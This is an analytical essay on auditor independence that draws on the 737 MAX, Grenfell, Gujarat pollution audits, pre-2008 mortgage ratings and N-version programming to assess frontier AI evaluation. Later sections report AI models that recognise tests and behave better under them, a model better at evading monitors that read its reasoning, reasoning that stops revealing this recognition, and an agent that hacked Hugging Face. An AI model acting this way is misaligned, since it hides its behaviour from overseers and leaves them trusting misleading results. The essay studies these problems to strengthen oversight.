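The fullest account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. To compete with Airbus's new A320neo, Boeing chose to update a design from the 1960s. The new aircraft had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct for this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor on the outside of the fuselage, although the aircraft carried two.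 If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

In 2013 Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an older function, to avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Boeing never classed MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn more attention from the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised the right concerns inside Boeing, about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or didn't investigate them enough, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

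In a flight simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the result, and no rule required it to.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same sequence killed 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

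Boeing's silence contributed to the failure, but so did the certification process. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process. But the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, because its guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models and communication gaps added to the problem. The process could fail without anyone breaking its rules because it left Boeing to judge which facts were important enough to pass on.

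The FAA probably needed better information to stop the 737 MAX, but even seeing the simulator result might not have been enough. The result would have given FAA engineers good reason to object, but the House committee collected examples, documented by career FAA officials, of managers overruling the agency's experts on other Boeing designs at the company's request. In a draft internal survey, 49 per cent of the FAA employees who responded believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

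Boeing's influence over testing also continued after the crashes. While the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests. Boeing had withheld a result about pilot reaction times before the crashes, so the FAA had good reason to guard the new tests closely. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases, both of which included allegations that Boeing had put undue pressure on staff doing delegated work for the FAA.

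### Grenfell Tower

British architects and builders rarely ran their own fire tests. They relied on certificates, and the certifying bodies relied on tests that manufacturers commissioned. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's Phase 2 report (2024) concluded that "systematic dishonesty" by the firms that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation was a very significant reason the tower had a combustible outer wall.

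Arconic made the panels on Grenfell Tower, thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into trays called cassettes, the form used on the tower. In a 2004 test, the cassettes burned far worse than the riveted panels. Arconic did not give this result to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifying body, so the certificate the BBA issued for the product in 2008 contained no warning to builders about the cassettes.

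Celotex, which made most of the insulation, went further. Its product failed a large-scale fire test in February 2014. For a second test in May, Celotex added fire-resistant boards at critical points in the test wall. The wall passed, and the test report did not mention the boards. According to the inquiry, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the laboratory that ran the test, was complicit. Celotex then marketed the insulation for buildings more than 18 metres tall.

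A third manufacturer, Kingspan, relied for years on a test from 2005, even though it changed the composition of its insulation in 2006. Later tests of walls containing the new version were disastrous, but Kingspan kept the product on the market.

The certifiers could have caught more of this. The inquiry blamed the BBA's incompetence and its "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers", who were the manufacturers paying for its certificates. The national accreditation body was supposed to check the certifiers, but it had much the same weakness because it depended too much on their candour.

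Manufacturers' control over tests explains only part of the failure, because officials also failed to act on a test of their own. In 2001 the BRE tested a wall with similar panels for the government, and the panels burned violently. The government kept the result confidential, which left builders and certifiers without the information, and did not tighten its guidance.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

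Inquiries begin with a disaster and work backwards, so they cannot show how often the same arrangement leads to an honest result. A randomised trial can, and Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) ran one in the Indian state of Gujarat, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and send a report to the state regulator. Because each plant chose and paid its auditor, an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the job to a competitor who would report lower ones.

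The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' reports. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent, so auditors were passing at least 88 per cent of the plants that broke the limit. Many of the false readings fell just below it.

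Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. Plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so their honesty depended partly on who chose, paid and checked them.

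The trial is the best evidence that dependence on the audited company causes false reports, but because it tested several changes together, it is unclear which did the most good. Random assignment and payment from a common pool might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. Gujarat's auditors also had an easier task than AI auditors, since they compared a meter reading with a legal limit. No equivalent meter exists for an AI system's willingness to deceive, so a biased auditor could give a favourable verdict without recording a false number, and a second auditor would find the bias harder to prove. The 80 per cent figure is therefore no guide to how much the same reform would improve AI audits.

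### Who decides what an AI evaluator sees

A developer usually decides who may test its model before release, for how long and in how much depth. Brundage and colleagues found that these terms appear in individually negotiated contracts, which regulators and the public rarely see. Developers can also substantially influence when a test takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published. Some evaluators receive funding from the developers they test. Most tests assess a system at a single point in time, and companies often update their systems afterwards without inviting evaluators back.

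One of the more open examples is the testing of GPT-5 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR had access to the model for about four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and could read its written reasoning, which most outsiders could not. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and noted that it applied to none of the other reports on its website. Readers could allow for OpenAI's influence, but they could not see what the report would have contained without it.

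In 2025 several AI evaluation organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a standard setting minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside tests. A common standard makes it harder for a developer to get weaker conditions by switching evaluators. It works only if enough evaluators turn down tests that don't meet it, but refusing could mean losing early access, which is valuable to a small organisation whose reputation depends on testing the newest models.

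Governments have more bargaining power, but the US government also depends on consent. Its testing centre, then called CAISI, obtained early access through voluntary agreements in May 2026, according to the accounting firm EY. Under the executive order that followed in June, the government asks for a month with an advanced model before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework for these reviews was confidential, and ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, and others called for its publication in a September letter to Trump. Confidentiality can protect trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government had enough access to reach its conclusions.

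Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without any of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments that protect the weights and prevent the developer from watching or influencing the test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that Anthropic does not sell. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors treat an unjustified refusal of access as a bad sign, as financial auditors do. That rule would not have helped the FAA get Boeing's simulator result, because nobody asked for it and so Boeing never had to refuse.

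### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from a few weeks of questioning a model to years of watching a company from the inside. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to make these differences clear. At each higher level, auditors get more access and have to take less on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
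|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some with safety filters switched off; company statements and a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's inner workings; test logs, records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples examined; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
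| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current practice had reached only the first level. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach it. They recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought the second could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, but considered the third very difficult and the fourth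 infeasible at the time.

The older cases show why second-level audits matter. A first-level auditor takes most of a company's statements at face value, and would have had little chance of discovering Boeing's simulator result. A second-level auditor repeats some internal tests, checks for cherry-picked results, and interviews staff in several departments. Those interviews might have included the representative who raised concerns in 2016.

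The failures at Grenfell have close parallels in AI testing. A developer keeps many versions of its models, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may correctly find the public version safe but miss a more dangerous one, just as a certificate based on riveted panels did not reflect the danger of cassettes. A model can also become riskier after a test if the developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, much as Kingspan kept using an old test after changing its insulation. At the second level, auditors confirm that the model they tested is the one customers receive. A comparable check on Celotex would have exposed the extra boards.

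In this scheme, auditors' payment changes more slowly than their access. The second level requires auditors to disclose their terms and not to depend too heavily on one client. Only the third requires someone other than the audited company to pay them. This is the reform closest to Gujarat's common pool, and Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be possible in early 2027 at best. Auditors cannot yet monitor every training run because doing so is technically difficult, but that is not a good reason to delay changing who pays them.

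### The White House accord

Six large AI companies have now accepted an arrangement closer to the one that Gujarat's reformers replaced. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that those controls work. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

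The companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" and that the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

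Outside auditors and independent directors usefully add to a company's own review, but these checks are not independent of one another if they all rely on what the company chooses to record and reveal. The company employs the internal team and hires the auditor, and the directors rely largely on reports from both. All of them could miss a fault that the company failed to test for.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped it design the controls, or agree on a scope that excludes the main risks. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may provide it. The complaint is still sound, since Enron's auditor had the same conflict when it judged systems it had helped to design.

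With only six signatories, a common pool would be fairly simple to set up. Each company could pay into a fund according to its size, and an outside body could assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few firms can assess a frontier model, and some already work for the developers. Even without random assignment, the outside body could choose the auditor and repeat some of the tests, so auditors would no longer have to please a company to be hired again.

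### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving outsiders much deeper access. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, he called on AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace, and suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify that they do. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

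Giving evaluators the access of an internal risk team and the right to publish would address several of the weaknesses in the 737 MAX case. With that access, they could find a worrying test result without knowing in advance that it existed. The right to publish would also let them make staff concerns known outside the company.

Two of the experts Krywko interviewed think closeness would create a new problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators with a desk and a badge to make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that the evaluators would gradually adopt the company's outlook even if nobody bribed or threatened them.

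The experience of Boeing's authorised representatives gives this objection some force, although their position was worse because they were Boeing employees and the company could directly affect their careers. Evaluators who worked for an outside organisation, stayed for a limited period and then moved to another developer would have less to lose by being unpopular. Keeping a distance from staff also has drawbacks. Chiodo argues that access to a million documents can be as useless as access to none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. An auditor who avoids the staff to stay impartial may never learn which documents to read.

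The power to remove information is harder to defend. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has already lost the argument on safety. Edwards expects companies to decide what to remove for commercial and political reasons. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. But "proprietary" could cover almost any detail of how a company trains or tests a model. Amodei's promise not to suppress unfavourable findings would be more credible if someone outside Anthropic decided whether each removal was justified. A government institute could do this, or a second auditor allowed to see the full text.

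### How much of the mechanism AI shares

Before release, frontier AI shares most of the conditions that let the 737 MAX pass review. The developer knows more than anyone else, runs most of the tests and largely decides what outsiders may examine. Staff warnings can also fail to change a company's behaviour. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before one of its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An outside evaluator might not have prevented the hack, but one who could speak to the worried staff would have had a better chance.

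Dishonesty like that at Grenfell is a separate issue from control over testing. A developer that controls testing can deceive others more easily, but its control isn't evidence that it does. The comparison with Boeing doesn't require such evidence, because much of what went wrong there was lawful non-disclosure and poor judgement.

Once developers release a model, they lose much of their control over who tests it. Almost nobody outside the industry could test a 737 MAX in a simulator, but anyone with an account can try to make a public AI model misbehave and report it publicly if it does. This makes it harder for a company to conceal faults for a long time, as Arconic did, if ordinary use can reveal them. Public testing gives less protection against faults that appear only when someone removes the filters, or in models that the company keeps for its own use. Brundage and colleagues expect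 non-public information to become more important for these reasons. A model may also change its behaviour when it recognises who is testing it.

AI also has several evaluators, whereas US aircraft certification had one main regulator. Having several can be useful. After the second 737 MAX crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and they did not need permission from Boeing or the FAA. But AI evaluators generally need the developer's permission to test a model before release, so having several of them does not make them independent. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, but two companies that regularly test each other's models may both soften their criticism.

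The best evidence against simple pessimism is that outside tests have already led companies to fix safety problems. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK and US government institutes found such problems before release and that developers then fixed them. The institutes did what a second safeguard should do by catching problems the companies had missed or left unrepaired. No law required the tests or the fixes.

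These successes are most informative about faults that a developer can fix easily. Both sides want to find such faults, and a developer has little reason to hide one it has repaired. The successes are much less informative about a fault that would delay a major release for months while competitors moved ahead. Boeing faced that kind of choice with the 737 MAX, since stricter certification and more pilot training would have taken time and reduced sales. An AI developer in the same position could still narrow the test, dispute the finding or release the model anyway. Under the present voluntary arrangements, an evaluator's main recourse would be to publish its findings, if its contract allowed it.

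## Shared tests and shared blind spots

An evaluator with full access to a model and complete freedom to publish can still miss a danger if its test has the same flaw as everyone else's. In the US mortgage market before 2008, banks, rating agencies and regulators all relied on ratings based on the same mistaken assumption about house prices.

### The mortgage ratings

Banks cut mortgage-backed securities, the bundles of home loans at the centre of the crisis, into slices called tranches. Borrowers' payments went to the top tranche first and losses fell on the bottom one first, so the top tranche could be fairly safe even if many of the loans were poor. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's graded each tranche separately and gave the top ones triple-A, the best grade.

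The lower tranches, with grades such as BBB, were harder to sell. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the final report of the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, explains how banks solved this problem. They pooled BBB tranches from many securities into a new product, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and cut that into tranches as well. The agencies rated most of the new product triple-A, although it consisted largely of tranches they had graded much lower.

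The upgrade depended on correlation, the tendency of the underlying securities to fail at the same time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, a large pool will lose only a few, and the investors who are paid first will still get their money. If they all depend on national house prices, they fail together and pooling protects almost nobody. Moody's estimated the correlation from a period when house prices were rising, few borrowers missed payments and the riskier kinds of mortgage were rare. It concluded that two mortgage securities were less likely to fail together than two securities backed by credit-card or car loans. The other major agencies took a similar approach.

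Gary Witt, a manager at Moody's, got permission to examine the mortgage securities inside a few CDOs to see whether the assumptions held, but a contract dispute prevented him from buying the software he needed. Meanwhile, the agencies based their CDO ratings on the ratings they had already given the underlying securities, so mistakes in those carried over to the CDOs.

Most deals had ratings from at least two agencies, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the agencies' views tended to be "in sync". The banks and fund managers who might have noticed the problem mostly relied on the agencies' judgment. Wing Chau, who ran two firms that managed CDOs, said the consistency of the ratings had lulled him into a sense of comfort. A former co-head of Deutsche Bank's CDO business said it had not been his job to decide whether the assumptions in the agencies' models were right.

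Regulators relied on the ratings too, and based some of their rules on how much capital a firm must hold on them. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after the crash, said that many regulators, including the SEC, had wrongly assumed that triple-A securities would stay easy to sell, according to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*. In the summer of 2007, Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke was still assuring the public that the trouble in risky mortgages would be contained.

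From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave triple-A ratings to 42,625 residential mortgage securities, 9,029 of them in 2006 alone, according to the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. Only six private companies in the United States had that rating in early 2010. The commission concluded that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) counted 36,346 tranches of all kinds that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them triple-A. A downgrade does not mean that investors lost their money, so these figures measure how wrong the ratings were, not how much investors lost.

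The agencies also had a motive to be generous, because the banks that issued the securities chose and paid them. But greed alone does not explain why Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the supposedly safest tranches and then lost heavily on them. A bank that knew the ratings were wrong would have tried to sell those tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that these firms had believed their own models. However, some firms knowingly sold securities built on loans that their own samples had shown to be substandard.

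In 2005 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned that investors might rely too heavily on ratings of these complicated products and end up with unexpected concentrations of risk. Several academics, including some who worked for regulators, gave similar warnings. They had thought about how the products worked instead of accepting the ratings. Their warnings changed little, partly because anyone who doubted the ratings had to argue against two rating agencies, the banks' models and years of good results. These looked like separate pieces of evidence, but they all came from the same rising market.

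### Programmers who never conferred

Experts who work separately might avoid a problem caused by shared data. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea in software. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program independently, then running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. This method, called N-version programming, would be very reliable if the versions failed independently. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control some of its wing surfaces.

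In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered their questions by email to avoid giving stray hints. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

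Individually, the programs were highly reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as the roughly 126 expected if each had failed at the same rate but independently of the others. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students' training doesn't seem to explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed each appeared at both universities. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of the same mistakes as others. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. One task was to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case.

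Another possible explanation is that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, which are harder to notice. If so, careful testing makes each product better but the remaining faults more alike. An outsider who looked only at each product's excellent record would then be most likely to overestimate the value of a second opinion.

A second program still helped a lot, though much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. The second program therefore caught about 98 per cent of the first one's failures. With independent failures, the pair would have failed together on fewer than one input in a million.

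The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, later objected more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

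When experts judge a product separately, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Working separately stops them from copying one another or deferring to a senior colleague, but it doesn't prevent a mistake that most competent people would make on the same problem.

### The tests that AI's checkers share

AI evaluators are less separate than those students because they often use the same tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring many systems, and it is useful because many people adopt it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found researchers concentrate on a few well-known datasets.

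The companies and the US government's institute also share tests of dangerous abilities. LAB-Bench is a set of biology questions from FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The institute used it to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in late 2024, and both companies used questions from it in their safety reports in 2025. Both companies also used virology questions from SecureBio, another nonprofit. Such written questions measure what a model knows about laboratory work better than they measure how much it would help a real person do it. If the gap between knowledge and practical help turned out to be large, the companies and the institute would all misjudge the risk in the same direction.

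Sometimes a developer pays for a test that others treat as independent. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch made this clear only after OpenAI had announced a record score in December 2024, so until then outsiders had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch kept some problems back to check for cheating, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the others.

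Developers can also game public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result will get an inflated score even if the variants are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer, and the site's operators disputed some of the findings.

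Other faults come from the test itself. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI had paid engineers to screen, became one of the industry's standard tests of coding. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that leading models, including its competitors', could reproduce some of the solutions from memory, and that more than half of the difficult tasks it re-examined would reject correct answers. By then, developers had been comparing their models on these tasks for well over a year.

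Whether an inflated score is dangerous depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge will look more dangerous than it is, causing a false alarm. But if a model has learned to do well on a test of good behaviour, it will look safer than it is. This second error is closer to a mistaken triple-A rating, and developers have less reason to look for it.

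### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models now write many of the questions in AI tests and grade many of the answers, and developers use them to monitor other models for misconduct. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have also begun to experiment again with N-version programming, which uses many versions of the same program, because language models have made each version so cheap to produce. How well language models serve either purpose depends largely on whether different models make different mistakes.

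*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that their mistakes overlapped substantially. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same design, made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

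Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement expected between accurate models. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models used as graders also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A model that replaces a human grader may therefore overlook mistakes it would have made itself.

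These results resemble those of the 1986 experiment, perhaps for similar reasons. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and the easy mistakes disappear first. However, both studies mostly used questions with known answers, which are a poor test of whether a monitor would notice a model sabotaging its own work. The studies are good evidence that a second model from another company does not provide an independent opinion, but they don't show how often two monitors would miss the same misconduct.

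A human check on a random sample of the grades would expose some of these shared errors, because people acquired most of their blind spots in different ways than models did. The main obstacle is that people cannot easily judge very long or difficult work, which is often why an evaluator used a model to grade it.

### A simulation of hidden tests

The usual remedy for gaming is to keep the test questions secret. Dave and colleagues simulated an AI market to explore what this might do. The market had six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers. In the main version, language models played the developers, the regulator and the funders, while the customers followed fixed rules. The simulation ran for 40 rounds, each representing about a month.

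Each developer's system had a level of ability in each of six areas, such as reasoning, coding and safety. Each of the 13 benchmarks rewarded a different mixture of these abilities, and each group of customers needed a different mixture. The developers could not see exactly what a benchmark rewarded, but they could learn from their scores and invest accordingly. Overall, the benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than customers did, so all the developers had a reason to improve in the same areas and neglect others.

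Dave and colleagues then measured the gap between a system's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched the benchmark. Moving from fully public to fully private tests narrowed this gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three, which represented instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The clinical benchmark shows how keeping a test secret could backfire. It was meant to reward mainly medical knowledge, but its hidden version gave slightly more credit for general reasoning, where the developers had already invested heavily. Scores rose even though the systems had become no more useful to customers. A hospital that trusted the hidden test because nobody could have studied for it would have been more misled than before.

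In this model, the changes came from what the hidden tests rewarded. When Dave and colleagues hid a test but kept the same mixture of abilities, the consistent pattern disappeared. They chose the mixtures and the customers' needs themselves, and starting with different benchmarks changed which gaps widened. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and it cannot show how often hidden tests mislead real customers. It does suggest that evaluators could check whether a private test measures the same thing as the public one it replaces.

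### Systems that recognise a test

Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if the system can tell it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It becomes a safety problem if the system behaves better in tests it recognises than in ordinary use, or hides an ability it would otherwise show.

An AI system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test gives all its evaluators the same misleading evidence, even if they work for rival organisations and wrote their tests separately. The mortgage agencies' errors came from their own data and models, so an analyst with better ones could have reached a different answer. Adding another evaluator of the AI system would help little unless that evaluator could observe it in conditions it did not recognise as a test.

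Similarly, every laboratory that followed the official emissions test got reassuring results for Volkswagen's diesel cars, because the cars' software detected the test and switched on the full pollution controls. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to cheat. An AI system might learn to act differently under test without anyone at the company intending it, but the test results would be just as misleading.

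OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026 with a system card describing its safety tests. The card reports more signs that the model could tell it was being tested, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The models may behave better at work, or the improvement may be partly due to their recognising simulations more often. The score alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

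A model may also respond to clues about who is using it. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same but varied the apparent identity of the person asking. Krywko recounts that when the person appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Employees of AI companies are among the people most likely to test a model before release.

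The average effect was small, which counts against the idea that today's tests are mostly for show. But the average could be small even if the effect on a few tasks was large. If a model changed one answer in a hundred, its overall score would barely move, and whether the change mattered would depend on which answer it was. Caution towards an apparent expert is also not necessarily deceptive, since people choose their words more carefully with specialists too.

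Transluce also observed that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this. If a model's reasoning does not mention a test, evaluators therefore cannot assume that the model failed to notice it.

The auditor Maurice Chiodo thinks evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is looking. The obvious source is records of ordinary use, which are the closest equivalent to measuring a car on the road. Steinhardt objects that sampling random interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems. It might show that a model gives bad advice to thousands of customers, but not what the model would do if someone gave it control of a power station. For rare and serious dangers, evaluators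 still need artificial tests, and have to make them realistic enough that the model cannot tell it is being tested.

How easily a model recognizes a test also depends on how artificial the test looks. The same model may spot a test with obvious signs of being artificial but miss one that closely copies a real job. Evaluators who build their tests differently therefore have some protection, provided they don't all leave the same clues. They could look for shared clues by removing them one at a time and checking whether the model behaves worse.

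### The case for common tests

Defenders of shared tests can point out that separate tests may be worse. Each developer could choose a test that its own model would pass, and nobody could say which model was safer. A shared test limits that choice and makes it easier to notice an odd result and repeat the test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, and it scored about 10 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent OpenAI had announced in December. The model versions and the amounts of computing differed, so the gap did not prove that anyone had cheated. But outsiders could see the gap and ask for an explanation because both organisations had used the same benchmark.

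Comparing test results works well for finding a fault that affects one developer or one laboratory, because the faulty result stands out. A flaw in the test itself shifts all the results together, so none stands out. Before 2008, investors could easily compare one triple-A security with another, and the comparison reassured them. They needed to compare the ratings with something else, such as the condition of the underlying loans.

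Private tests can supply that second comparison, and developers and government institutes already have some. Their value depends on how they differ from the public ones. A secret set of biology questions prevents memorisation, but if the questions are of the same type as the public ones, it will be no better at measuring practical help. A trial in which people attempt a harmless laboratory task with and without a model's assistance would have different weaknesses. It would also cost more and take longer, so evaluators could not repeat it for every new version.

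Knight and Leveson recommended something similar for software. They noted that hardware designers study how several parts could fail at once and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make backup systems different. An AI institute could likewise list what its tests share with the developer's, such as the questions, the grading model or the signs that a test is under way, and then change those features. Even imperfect differences would be useful, as they were in the pairs of student programs.

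Shared tests become more dangerous when regulators treat a pass as sufficient. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols, as Dave and colleagues note. This makes it harder for a developer to choose an easy test. But if a pass on the standard test satisfied the law, customers and insurers, few people would have a reason to pay for a different one.

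## Regulators who rely on the industry's expertise

A regulator can notice that a standard test is flawed only if it has specialists who understand the technology at least as well as the people who wrote the test. Many of those specialists work for the companies it regulates. Japan's nuclear regulators had this problem for decades, and after the Fukushima disaster an independent commission concluded that the regulators and the power company had in effect swapped roles.

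### How the roles reversed at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant under two regulators. The Nuclear Safety Commission issued guidelines, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) applied them to the operators. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power.

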